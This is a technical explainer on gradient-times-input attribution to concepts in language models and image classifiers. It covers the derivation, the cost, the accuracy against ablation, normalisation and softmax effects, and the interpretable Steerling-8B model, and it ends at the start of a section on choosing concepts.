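# Gradient-times-input attribution to concepts: how the scores are computed, when they mislead and how to check them

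## What a concept attribution score measures and how it is computed

Gradient-times-input attribution estimates how much each concept inside a neural network contributed to a particular output. A concept is a unit of meaning that a person can recognise, such as "France" or "kidney failure", tied to a variable or direction inside the network. Its score is how active it is multiplied by how steeply the output rises or falls with it. Researchers use these scores to find out what a model relied on. For instance, *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (Mu and Chen, 2026) scores the concepts behind a model's prediction that a patient will die within thirty days of leaving hospital, so that a clinician can check whether the prediction rests on the illness or on the formatting of the discharge note.

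### From a hidden state to a logit

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It represents each token with a hidden state, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each layer computes updates from the hidden states and adds them to those states. A token's final hidden state is therefore the sum of its initial vector and every update the layers added. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) identifies this additive structure, known as the residual stream, as the property that makes attribution possible.

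To turn the last hidden state into a prediction, the model first normalises it (rescales it to a standard size) and then multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which holds one column of weights for every token in the vocabulary. The product with the column for "Paris" is the logit of "Paris", a raw score for that token. A function called softmax converts all the logits into probabilities. In the notation of *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), with $h_L$ for the last hidden state, LN for the normalisation and $W_U$ for the unembedding matrix:

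$$y = \text{Softmax}(\text{LN}(h_L)\,W_U)$$

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) leaves out the normalisation and writes the logits as $h_L W_U$. Each logit then splits exactly into shares, one for each term in the sum that makes up $h_L$. With the normalisation included, the split is exact only if the analyst treats the rescaling factor as a constant.

Splitting the last hidden state this way is called direct logit attribution, and it counts only what a term contributes directly to the logit. What an early layer adds also affects the logit indirectly, because later layers use it to compute what they add. A gradient taken at the early layer covers both the direct and indirect effects, which is the main reason to use one.

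### Writing the hidden state as a sum of concepts

Concept attribution cuts the hidden state up by meaning instead of by layer:

$$h = a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + \dots + a_n v_n + r$$

Each $v_i$ is a concept direction, the vector that concept $i$ adds to the hidden state when it is active. Each $a_i$ is a concept activation, which measures how strongly the concept is present at this token. The remainder $r$ is the part of the hidden state that the concepts leave unexplained. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) found that this error made up 1 to 15% of the variance of the activations in Pythia-70M, a small language model, so they gave it its own attribution score. A large error score suggests that the explanation lies partly outside the list of concepts.

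Most of the recent work takes its concepts from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that learns to express a model's activations as a sum of a few directions, called latents, from a large dictionary. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises or caps the number of active latents. Mu and Chen's SAEs have 8,192 latents, of which at most 64 can be active at each token. The training uses no concept labels, so researchers have to interpret the latents afterwards. Mu and Chen show a language model the ten contexts in which a latent is most active and ask it to describe what they share.

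A researcher who already has a concept in mind can instead collect texts that contain it and texts that don't, then find the direction that best separates the two sets of hidden states. The concept activation is the component of the hidden state along that direction. Marks and colleagues object that such methods require people to choose the concept in advance, which is little help when nobody anticipated the mechanism. A handful of directions also accounts for only a small part of the hidden state, so most of it ends up in the remainder.

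SAEs and labelled examples both provide concepts for describing a model that has already been trained. A concept bottleneck is a layer built into the model during training that sends its computation through named concepts, as in the language model Steerling-8B. The model itself then computes with the concept activations.

### Deriving the score

Call the single number under explanation the target output, $m$. It might be a logit, a difference between two logits or a log-probability. Everything the model does between the chosen layer and $m$ is some function $F$ of the hidden state, so $m = F(h)$. Backpropagation, the same procedure that computes gradients during training, yields the gradient $g = \nabla F(h)$, which holds the rate at which $m$ changes with each coordinate of $h$. Raising $a_i$ a little moves $h$ by that amount along $v_i$. By the chain rule, the slope of the target output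 with respect to the concept is then

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i} = g \cdot v_i$$

The gradient-times-input score multiplies this slope by the distance between the concept activation and its baseline $a_i^0$, the value that stands for "absent" or "ordinary":

$$s_i = (a_i - a_i^0)\,(g \cdot v_i)$$

The reason for multiplying these two quantities becomes clear from the experiment that the score is meant to replace. Ablation means setting a concept activation to its baseline and running the rest of the model again. Write $\delta_i$ for $a_i - a_i^0$. Ablation changes the hidden state from $h$ to $h - \delta_i v_i$, and its effect is $E_i = F(h) - F(h - \delta_i v_i)$, the amount of target output that disappears with the concept. Expanding $F$ in a Taylor series around $h$ gives

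$$E_i = \delta_i\,(g \cdot v_i) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta_i^2\, v_i^\top H v_i + \dots$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope itself changes. The first term is the score. So the score is a first-order estimate of the effect of ablation, exact when the slope stays the same all the way from the actual activation to the baseline. Otherwise the leading error grows with the square of the distance. (Integrated gradients, a costlier relative, averages the slope along the way.) This fits the experience of the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda: Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, reports that the estimate is decent for small pieces of a model's activations, such as the output of one attention head, and bad for an entire residual stream.

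Gradient times input uses the slope at the actual input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the method as an expansion around the origin, but its formula takes the derivative at the actual input, so the expansion is around that input. The distinction matters when the slope at zero differs from the slope at the actual input.

The baseline can also come from a second prompt. Activation patching replaces an internal activation with its value from another prompt and measures the change in the output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists interchange intervention and causal tracing among the method's other names. In an example from Marks and colleagues, a model reads "The teacher" with one activation swapped for its value on "The teachers". They measure how far the swap moves the model's preference between "is"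 and "are". Attribution patching uses a gradient to estimate this change. It is a gradient-times-input score whose baseline is the activation on the other prompt.

Published formulas differ in sign and in where they take the gradient. With the definition above, a positive score means that the concept raised the target output. Marks and colleagues subtract in the other order (output after the change minus output before), so a supporting concept gets a negative score. Nanda takes the gradient at the altered prompt and estimates how much of the original answer a patch would restore. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) take the gradient at the original prompt in *AtP* and estimate how much a patch would destroy. The two estimates can differ if the model isn't linear.

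### A linear example

Suppose a model has to continue a sentence and the target output is the logit of "Paris". Two concepts are active: "France", with activation 2.0 and slope 1.5, and "cooking", with activation 0.5 and slope −2. The remainder contributes 0.4, and the baselines are zero. If the logit is a linear function of the concepts, it is

$$1.5 \times 2.0 + (-2) \times 0.5 + 0.4 = 2.4$$

The scores are 3.0 for "France" and −1.0 for "cooking". Ablating "France" lowers the logit from 2.4 to −0.6, and ablating "cooking" raises it from 2.4 to 3.4, so both changes match the scores exactly. The scores also add up to 2.0, the difference between the logit (2.4) and its value with both concepts at baseline (0.4). This property is called completeness. Mu and Chen note that in the linear case their own score also reduces to the concept's activation times a fixed weight.

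When concepts interact, the scores can agree with single-concept ablations and still fail completeness. If we add 0.3 times the product of the two activations to the logit, the logit becomes 2.7, the slopes become 1.65 and −1.4, and the scores become 3.3 and −0.7. Each score still matches the effect of ablating that concept alone, because the logit is linear in each concept when the other is held fixed. But the scores now add up to 2.6, while ablating both concepts together lowers the logit by only 2.3, because both scores include the interaction term.

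### The procedure and its cost

For a language model and a set of concepts at one layer, the computation runs as follows.

1. Fix the layer, the target output, the concepts and the baseline.
2. Run the model on the prompt. Store the hidden state and the concept activations at every token.
3. Run one backward pass from the target output to the stored hidden states. The model's weights stay as they are; the gradients wanted here are those with respect to activations, which ordinary training code discards.
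4. Multiply the gradient at each token by all the concept directions at once, in a single matrix product. The result is the slope for every concept at every token.
5. Multiply each slope by the concept activation minus its baseline.
6. Add up a concept's scores over the tokens, keeping their signs, to estimate the effect of ablating it everywhere in the prompt.

One backward pass is thus enough to score all the concepts, while ablation needs a separate forward pass for each. Mu and Chen processed their whole test set in about six minutes on one graphics processor. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) of OpenAI typically use an SAE with two million latents, and they rule out ablating each one because it would take too much compute. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass, since the second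 prompt needs its own run. Nanda gives the example of GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 attention heads. Patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes, while the gradient method takes the equivalent of about four, a 30,000-fold reduction. Patching individual neurons would take even more passes. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters.

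The shortcut's accuracy varies from case to case. Mu and Chen ablated about 180 latents on each of 30 documents, excluding documents on which the model was close to certain, and compared the true effects with the scores. The rank correlation averaged 0.976, but the mean relative error was 0.38, so the ranking was nearly right while the sizes were often well off. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, found a much weaker match when they scored the connections between components of a small model that completes Python documentation. The scores explained 27% of the variance in the true patching effects and overstated them by a factor of about two. Both results suggest using the scores to draw up a shortlist. Kramár and colleagues do this, working down the ranking and checking each candidate with real activation patching.

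Adding scores, as in step 6, makes sense within a layer but not across layers. As Nanda points out, a later activation depends on earlier ones, so a total across layers would count the same influence twice.

### Present, influential or contributing

People often confuse three quantities that can rank the same concepts in entirely different orders. Here is the linear example again with two more concepts, neither of which changes the logit of 2.4.

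| Concept | Activation | Slope | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| cooking | 0.5 | −2 | −1.0 |
| Eiffel Tower | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| English prose | 5.0 | 0 | 0 |

The activation measures how strongly a concept is present. It is highest for "English prose", although the logit of "Paris" does not depend on that concept. The slope measures how much the logit would change if a concept's activation changed. It is steepest for "Eiffel Tower", so the logit would jump if that concept became active. But "Eiffel Tower" is not active in this sentence, so it can't be part of the reason for the logit the model produced. Only the product of activation and slope ranks "France" first.

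Dupre la Tour and Mossing make the same distinction between gradient and product. They recommend the gradient for steering a model towards some text by adding a concept direction to its hidden states, and the product for finding which concepts caused a text. They add that, when looking for causes, the text should be one the model itself generated, since a completion written by a person or another model has no causes inside this model.

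### From saliency maps to concepts

The method grew out of attempts to explain image classifiers, which at first used the gradient alone. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear classifier, in which the size of a pixel's weight gives the pixel's importance. A deep network has no such weights, so they used the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel at the given image, which can be computed in one backward pass. The resulting saliency map marks the pixels where a small change would affect the score the most.

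In *Not Just A Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) multiplied the gradient by the input and observed that the product is a first-order estimate of the effect of setting the input to zero. Later papers tend to credit the idea to this paper's 2017 successor. The product improved on plain saliency maps, but they argued for a rival method, DeepLIFT. They also showed what is now the best-known weakness of gradient times input, which is that a unit that is switched off has a gradient of zero even when its being off carries information. In their test on DNA sequences, where the right answer depended on two patterns occurring together, gradient times input missed one of them.

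Researchers then applied the method to components inside the network instead of pixels. Kramár and colleagues trace this use of the Taylor expansion to papers from 2016 and 2017, and date Nanda's attribution patching to 2022. Syed and colleagues later extended attribution patching to the connections between components. On two of three tasks, their version was better than a slower search using real patching at recovering circuits (the parts of a network responsible for a task) that people had worked out by hand, even though its estimates only loosely matched the true effects.

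Attention heads and neurons are hard to interpret, though, so scoring them explains little. Marks and colleagues scored SAE latents instead, treating the latents and the SAE's error as parts of the model's computation. On four grammar tasks, fewer than 100 latents and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison somewhat favors the latents, because the error terms are large and coarse. Latents have another advantage over pixels, which is that the same latent recurs across tokens and prompts. Dupre la Tour and Mossing use this to average a latent's scores and reduce noise.

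Gradient scores no longer lead the benchmarks for locating the parts of a model that matter to a task. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) trains a mask to rank components by the order in which to keep them to preserve the model's behaviour. This method scored 5.6 on the leaderboard of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, against 1.95 for the runner-up. It needs a training run over many pairs of prompts, and it yields an ordering of components for a task rather than an amount for one logit on one prompt. Arora and colleagues also prove that the first gradient step of their training is itself a gradient-times-input score, computed with the mask partly applied.

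### Four choices behind every score

Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that anyone who publishes a score should state the assumptions behind it. A concept score depends mostly on four choices.

The layer determines which part of the computation $F$ covers. A score at a late layer reflects how the last few steps used a concept, but not how the model computed it. The target output determines which effect the score measures. If a concept raises the logits of "Paris" and "London" equally, its score is large for the "Paris" logit but zero for the difference between the two logits. Only concepts in the chosen set can receive a score, so the contribution of any other concept goes into the remainder or is attributed to a related concept.

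A concept's score depends on the baseline that the actual run is compared with. In the linear example, "France" scored 3.0 against a baseline of zero. If the model had been reading a travel guide to France, the concept's usual activation might be 1.5, and using that as the baseline would cut the score to 0.75.

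## Choosing the layer and the output to explain

A gradient-times-input score exactly equals the effect of ablating a concept when everything between the concepts and the target output is linear. Most of a language model is nonlinear, but its last step is nearly linear, and one recent model makes that step fully linear by design. In that model the score has no approximation error, so any remaining problems with it must have another cause.

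### A model whose logits split exactly

Steerling-8B is a language model with 8 billion parameters that the company Guide Labs released in February 2026. It is a diffusion model, meaning that it fills in masked tokens within a block of text instead of always predicting the next one. For attribution this matters little, because the model still computes a hidden state at each position and a logit for each candidate token. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe a concept module that sits between the transformer and the unembedding matrix and rewrites the hidden state $h$ as a sum of three parts:

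$$\bar{h} = \sum_i k_i K_i + \sum_j u_j U_j + \varepsilon$$

The first sum runs over known concepts, whose labels existed before training. Each has a learned direction $K_i$ and an activation $k_i$ between 0 and 1. The second sum runs over discovered concepts, which the model developed during training without labels. The residual $\varepsilon$ is the part that the two sums do not reproduce. Guide Labs' release post *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports about 33,000 known and 100,000 discovered concepts. From the second stage of training onwards, at most 32 known and 128 discovered concepts enter the sums at each token, so a logit has at most 160 concept terms.

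With $W_y$ for the weights belonging to token $y$, the logit is

$$\ell_y = \sum_i k_i\,(K_i \cdot W_y) + \sum_j u_j\,(U_j \cdot W_y) + \varepsilon \cdot W_y$$

Each concept term is an activation times a slope, which makes it a gradient-times-input score with a baseline of zero. It can be computed without a backward pass. The slope $K_i \cdot W_y$ does not depend on the prompt, so a known concept always raises the logits of the same tokens and lowers the logits of the same others, in the same proportions, and only its activation varies. To score a longer passage, Madsen and colleagues sum a concept's terms over the positions in the passage, using the logit of the token the model produced at each position.

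The split is exact by construction. Since $\varepsilon$ is defined as the leftover, $\bar{h}$ equals $h$ whatever the concepts are. Replacing all 133,000 directions with random vectors would change the residual, but the split would still be exact. This definition also affects ablation checks of the scores. If $\varepsilon$ keeps its original value, setting $k_i$ to zero lowers the logit by exactly the concept's score. If the code recomputes $\varepsilon$ afterwards, the residual replaces what the concept contributed and the logit does not change. For the same reason, a backward pass that runs through the definition of $\varepsilon$ returns a slope of zero for every concept.

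So the split is informative only to the extent that the concepts carry the logit. Madsen and colleagues warn of a failure they call residual domination, in which the decomposition is "algebraically exact but practically vacuous". They work against it in training by randomly dropping parts of the residual and by training the discovered concepts to reproduce whatever the known ones leave over. To measure the result they use

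$$\frac{|\hat{k} \cdot W_y| + |\hat{u} \cdot W_y|}{|\hat{k} \cdot W_y| + |\hat{u} \cdot W_y| + |\varepsilon \cdot W_y|}$$

where $\hat{k}$ and $\hat{u}$ stand for the two sums. Averaged over held-out text, this fraction was 0.851 after pretraining, 0.876 after the second stage and 0.893 after instruction tuning. About a tenth of the total therefore still goes to the residual.

That figure needs careful reading because it pools known and discovered concepts, and the discovered ones have no meaning fixed in advance. As Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* explains, people identify them afterwards by looking at which vocabulary tokens their directions favour, so interpreting them is much like interpreting SAE latents. Taking absolute values also hides cancellation. If the known concepts contribute 10 to a logit, the discovered ones −8 and the residual 1, the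 fraction is 18/19, or about 0.95, yet the residual makes up a third of the final logit of 3.

It is unclear how much the model needs its residual, because the two available tests gave different results. Guide Labs removed the residual from the trained model and found only a small effect on several benchmarks. Madsen and colleagues trained a smaller model, with about a billion parameters, without a residual from the start. Its validation loss ended well above that of the ordinary version, and its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, levelled off at about 0.31 instead of 0.36. Both results could hold if the residual matters mostly during training. Randomly dropping the residual during training would also have made Steerling-8B more robust to its removal. The residual's share also depends on engineering decisions. In another small-scale test, storing the discovered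 concepts in a compressed form, which saves a great deal of memory, lowered the concepts' share from about 0.90 to 0.80.

*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier version of the design with no residual, so the concept terms alone add up to the logit. Even an exact split of the logit doesn't explain why a concept was active, because it takes the activation $k_i$ as given, although the whole transformer went into computing it. Ismail and colleagues treat this as a separate attribution problem. They make the concept activation the target output and apply integrated gradients to the input tokens, with the mask token's embedding as the baseline. An input token scores highly if moving from the mask to that token raises the concept's activation.

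Together, the two steps trace the prompt's effect on the output through the concepts. The concept-to-output scores are exact, but the prompt-to-concept scores are estimates because dozens of nonlinear layers lie between the prompt and the concepts. Even an exact score doesn't show that a concept's label is accurate. A variable named "sports" may also carry information about gender, a problem known as concept leakage.

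### Why the methods agree in the last layer

Researchers on image classifiers had already studied the same linear step. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, looked at the activations that feed a classifier's final linear map, the counterpart of a language model's last hidden state. They approximated those activations by a sum of concept directions $v_i$ with activations $a_i$. If $w$ holds the weights for the class and $b$ is a constant, the class logit is

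$$y = \sum_i a_i\,(v_i \cdot w) + b$$

They then worked out what each of several attribution methods yields for this formula. With a baseline of zero, the results are as follows.

| Method | What it does | Score in the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient alone | takes the slope | $v_i \cdot w$ |
| Gradient times input | multiplies slope and activation | $a_i\,(v_i \cdot w)$ |
| Integrated gradients | averages the slope on the way from zero | $a_i\,(v_i \cdot w)$ |
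| Occlusion | sets one concept to zero and runs the rest again | $a_i\,(v_i \cdot w)$ |
| RISE | averages the output over random masks that keep the concept | a constant plus $\tfrac{1}{2}a_i\,(v_i \cdot w)$ |
| VarGrad | takes the variance of the slope under added noise | 0 |

(The appendix of the paper puts an extra factor of one half in front of integrated gradients. The slope is constant along the path, so the factor should be one; the ranking is the same either way.)

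Four of these methods rank the concepts identically, and Fel and colleagues use matroid theory to prove that no other ranking does better on a deletion test. This test removes the concepts one at a time, highest score first, and records the logit after each removal. The faster the logit falls, the better the ranking. When the logit is a sum, removing a concept lowers it by that concept's score, regardless of which others have already been removed. After $n$ removals, the logit has fallen by the sum of the removed concepts' scores, which is largest when those are the $n$ highest scores. The same ranking is also optimal for the insertion test, which starts with no concepts and adds them one at a time. A third test removes random groups of concepts and correlates the drop in the logit with the sum of their scores, and the four methods reach a correlation of exactly 1.

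In the last layer, there is therefore no reason to use anything more elaborate than gradient times input. The theorem does not cover the gradient alone, which gives every image the same ranking. It also concerns the class logit, not the probability, and a concept can change one without changing the other. Finally, the classifier in the theorem receives the sum of concepts instead of the real activations, so the ranking is optimal for a model that runs on an approximation of its last layer. That approximation is rather rough, with a relative error between 0.57 and 0.75 on three networks under the factorisation that Fel and colleagues preferred.

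### What changes in earlier layers

Between an earlier layer and the output there are nonlinear steps, and the effect of removing a concept then depends on which other concepts are still there. A small case shows how the theorem fails. Let the target output be

$$m = a_1 a_2 + 0.8\,a_3$$

with all three activations equal to 1, so that $m = 1.8$. Gradient times input gives the concepts 1, 1 and 0.8, and so does occlusion. Integrated gradients gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, because the slope for $a_1$ is $a_2$, which averages one half on the way up from zero. The methods no longer agree on which concept matters most.

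Neither ranking gives the best deletion order. If we follow gradient times input and remove concepts 1, 2 and 3 in turn, the output falls to 0.8, stays there because the product is already zero, and then falls to 0. If we follow integrated gradients, we remove concept 3 first and get 1.0, 0 and 0. The best order is 1, 3, 2, which gives 0.8, 0 and 0. Finding it requires knowing that concepts 1 and 2 work only as a pair, and a single score per concept, computed with all the others in place, doesn't show this.

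Fel and colleagues also ran the tests at four depths of ResNet50, an image classifier, and averaged the results over ten classes of images. On all three tests, the scores of the eight methods they compared became more faithful towards the end of the network. This is a reason to expect larger errors from early layers, but a weak reason to prefer late ones. Some of the improvement comes from having less computation left to approximate, and even an accurate score in the last layer can leave out what the user wanted to know.

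Moving to another layer also means finding the concepts again, because a direction that works at one depth may not work at another. Madsen and colleagues took directions from the concept module of Steerling-8B, where they have an exact meaning for the output, and added them to the hidden states a few layers earlier to see whether the corresponding concepts would become active later in the model. After pretraining, roughly a third of the concepts, mainly less frequent ones, never became active, however strong the addition. Madsen and colleagues think this happened because the model had not been trained with such additions, and the response improved once they trained the model for it.

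The choice of layer should therefore depend on the question. The last layer can be used to explain why a model chose "Paris" rather than "Paris" followed by a comma. Finding out which facts in a discharge note led to a prediction of death requires a layer where those facts are still separate from one another and from the prediction. Attribution at such a layer introduces an approximation error, which has to be measured by real ablations at the same layer.

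### How normalisation breaks the accounting

Steerling-8B's equations have no normalisation between the concept module and the logits. Most language models normalise the last hidden state, which is enough to stop the scores from adding up to the logit, even though only one linear map follows the normalisation.

Suppose that a model rescales its last hidden state to a fixed length before computing the logit. Multiplying $h$ by 2, or by any positive number $c$, then leaves the logit as it was: $F(ch) = F(h)$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $c$ and setting $c = 1$ gives

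$$h \cdot \nabla F(h) = 0$$

Now write $h$ as a sum of concepts plus a remainder $r$, and $g$ for the gradient. The equation becomes

$$\sum_i a_i\,(g \cdot v_i) + g \cdot r = 0$$

These terms are the zero-baseline gradient-times-input scores plus the remainder's score. They sum to zero for every prompt and token, whatever the logit's value, so percentages of the logit computed from these scores are meaningless.

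A two-dimensional example shows how rescaling affects the scores. Let $h = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, and let the logit be the first coordinate after rescaling, $h_1/|h| = 0.6$. The slope is $1/5 - 9/125 = 0.128$ with respect to $h_1$ and $-12/125 = -0.096$ with respect to $h_2$. Multiplying by 3 and 4 gives scores of 0.384 and −0.384. Treating the length as a constant gives 0.6 and 0 instead. The true effects come from setting each coordinate to zero in turn and rescaling again. Removing $h_1$ lowers the logit from 0.6 to 0, while removing $h_2$ raises it to 1.

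| | Score, length free to vary | Score, length held at 5 | Effect of ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1 = 3$ | 0.384 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| $h_2 = 4$ | −0.384 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Sum | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Neither version scores both coordinates correctly. Holding the length fixed restores the sum and gives $h_1$ exactly the right score, but it omits the effect of $h_2$, which lowers the logit by lengthening the vector and so leaves $h_1$ a smaller share after rescaling. Letting the length vary includes this effect but understates $h_1$ by more than a third.

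The relation between the two versions holds in general. If $m$ is the logit, then

$$s_i^{\text{free}} = s_i^{\text{fixed}} - m\,q_i, \qquad q_i = \frac{a_i\,(v_i \cdot h)}{|h|^2}$$

where $q_i$ is the concept's share of the squared length of $h$. The shares add up to one, remainder included, so the corrections take away exactly the whole logit. The formula also shows when to worry. Consider a logit of 20 and a concept at right angles to everything else that makes up 1% of the squared length. If its score is 0.5 with the length fixed, it is 0.3 with the length free, and ablating it lowers the logit by 0.40. The truth lies about halfway because the gradient overstates, by a factor of two, how much a small concept's removal shortens the vector. A concept with 30% of the squared length and no connection to the token at all would get −6. Ablating it would raise the logit by 3.9, so the sign is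 right, but a reader could easily mistake a direction that is merely large for one that argues against the answer.

The sum is exactly zero only for the last hidden state. If $h$ comes from an earlier layer, the layers after it add updates to the residual stream that do not grow in proportion to $h$, so the output depends on the scale of $h$. But normalisation happens in every layer, and other parts of a transformer have the same problem.

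Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, traced gradient-times-input scores through a transformer component by component. They asked whether the scores of a component's inputs add up to the scores of its outputs, a property they call conservation. If every component had it, the scores of the input tokens would add up to the model's output. For layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, they found

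$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\text{Var}[x]}{\epsilon + \text{Var}[x]}\right)\sum_j R(y_j)$$

where $R$ is the score and $\epsilon$ a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.00001, a typical value, the bracket is about 0.00001. Nearly the whole total vanishes in one step, which is the zero-sum result again with the small constant included.

Attention heads break conservation differently. An attention head outputs a weighted average of the vectors at other tokens, and computes the weights from those same vectors. A token thus affects the output through what the head copies from it and also through how much attention it attracts. Under a simplifying assumption about averages, Ali and colleagues show that the inputs' scores exceed the outputs' by

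$$2\sum_j \text{Cov}_j(q, x) \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}$$

Here $f$ is the model's output, $y_j$ is the head's output at token $j$, and the covariance is between the vectors $x$ and the matching scores $q$ that determine the attention weights. The factor of two arises because each matching score is a product of two vectors, and gradient times input counts the product once for each vector. The covariance is rarely zero, since the matching scores depend on the vectors $x$. Normalisation always shrinks the total, but attention can raise or lower it, so some heads get too much credit and others too little.

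In a transformer trained to classify handwritten digits, the scores should have added up to the output, but their sums were almost anticorrelated with it. When Ali and colleagues treated the attention weights and the normalisation factor as constants during the backward pass, and otherwise computed gradient times input as before, the sums followed the output closely. They attribute the small remaining deviations to constant terms in the linear layers.

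Better sums do not guarantee better rankings, so they also tested the order of the scores. They started from an empty input, added back the tokens (or, for images and molecules, the nodes of a graph) from highest score to lowest, and measured how quickly the probability of the correct class recovered. On SST-2, a set of film reviews, plain gradient times input reached 0.847 on this measure. Fixing the attention weights raised it to 0.855, fixing the normalisation factor to 0.907 and fixing both to 0.908. On all nine datasets, the normalisation fix helped more than the attention fix, and the combination did best. These were scores for input tokens in small classifiers, not for concepts in large language models, but large language models have the same components, so the results suggest dealing with normalisation first.

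### Choosing between a logit, a probability and a difference

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit changes no probability. A concept that raises all logits equally therefore has no effect on what the model writes, but it still gets a positive score when the output being explained is a single logit.

This makes the scores on a single logit partly arbitrary. Adding the same vector $c$ to every token's unembedding weights shifts all the logits at a position by the same amount, $h \cdot c$. The altered model gives every text exactly the same probability as the original, but each concept's score on each logit changes by $a_i\,(v_i \cdot c)$. The shift would also change the 0.893 that Madsen and colleagues report for Steerling-8B, because their measure divides up single logits.

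Taking the log-probability as the target output removes the problem. Its slope with respect to the chosen token's own logit is $1 - p_y$, where $p_y$ is the token's probability, and its slope with respect to any other logit is minus that token's probability. A concept's score on the log-probability is therefore

$$s_i^{\log p} = s_i^{(y)} - \sum_k p_k\, s_i^{(k)}$$

where $s_i^{(k)}$ is its score on the logit of token $k$. In words, it is the concept's score on the chosen logit minus its average score on all logits, weighted by probability. Anything that a concept does to all logits alike drops out.

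The new difficulty is the factor $1 - p_y$. Take a concept that contributes 3 to the chosen logit and nothing to the others. Its score on the logit is 3 however confident the model is, and if the logit is linear, so is the effect of ablation. Its score on the log-probability shrinks quickly:

| Probability of the chosen token | Score on the log-probability | True effect of ablation on the log-probability |
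|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.07 |
| 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.17 |

The true effect shrinks too, because when the token's probability is near 1, removing some of its support may barely lower it. But the score shrinks faster, and at a probability of 0.99 it is nearly six times too small. This matters most when scores are averaged over many prompts, because prompts where the token's probability is high contribute little to the average. The plain probability is a worse choice of output, because its slope with respect to the chosen logit is $p_y(1 - p_y)$, so scores also vanish when the token is very unlikely.

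A difference between two logits avoids both problems. Anything that raises all logits equally cancels out, and the slopes with respect to the two logits are 1 and −1 regardless of the model's confidence. The difference is also easy to interpret, because it is the logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities. It reduces the problem with normalisation too, because the correction $m\,q_i$ from the last section is proportional to the target output. Two logits of 20 and 18 differ by only 2, so the correction for the concept with 1% of the squared length falls from 0.2 to 0.02.

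What a difference requires is a choice of rival, and the rival largely determines the answer. Suppose that only three tokens are in the running and that three concepts make up their logits entirely:

| Concept | Paris | Lyon | London |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| capital city | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| travel writing | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Logit | 6.5 | 4.5 | 3.6 |

The probabilities are then 0.84 for "Paris", 0.11 for "Lyon" and 0.05 for "London". Four reasonable target outputs give these scores:

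| Concept | Logit of Paris | Log-probability of Paris | Paris minus London | Paris minus Lyon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 3.0 | 0.16 | 2.9 | 0.2 |
| capital city | 2.0 | 0.20 | 0 | 1.8 |
| travel writing | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"France" is the main reason for "Paris" rather than "London" but is almost irrelevant to "Paris" rather than "Lyon". For the log-probability, "capital city" scores slightly higher than "France" because each rival is weighted by its probability, and "Lyon" is more probable than "London". For the single logit, "travel writing" also gets credit, although it made no difference to the choice. Each column is correct but explains a different output, so a claim such as "the model relied mostly on France" is incomplete unless it specifies the output.

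A difference of logits is the better choice when the task supplies a rival answer, such as "is" against "are", yes against no, or the correct answer against the particular error under investigation. If the two answers run to several tokens, the logits to compare are those at the first token where the answers differ. Ali and colleagues used such a difference to look for gender bias in DistilBERT, a small language model that classified film reviews as positive or negative in their test. They explained the positive output minus the negative one, so a name's score reflected only its effect on the difference between the two. Male and female names had similar distributions of scores. The names that contributed most to a positive verdict were common Western male ones such as "lee" and "barry", while "saddam hussein" and "castro" were among those that contributed most to a negative one.

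In open-ended text, there is often no natural rival token to compare with the chosen one. The log-probability of the chosen token is then the obvious target, and its values for successive tokens add up to the log-probability of the whole passage. If the model is so confident that the scores nearly vanish, one can instead explain the chosen logit minus the average logit over the vocabulary. This target is also unchanged when every logit shifts by the same amount, and its slope with respect to the chosen logit stays close to 1 at any level of confidence. However, most of the vocabulary was never a plausible continuation, so a concept can score highly just for separating "Paris" from punctuation marks and fragments of code.

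## Choosing the concepts: correlated, overlapping and mixed concepts

When we computed the scores for "Paris" in the last section, we assumed that the vector labelled "France" represents France. Computing the scores doesn't test this assumption. If the label is wrong or incomplete, the scores will be credited to the wrong concept, however accurate the gradient is.

### Directions learned from mixed examples

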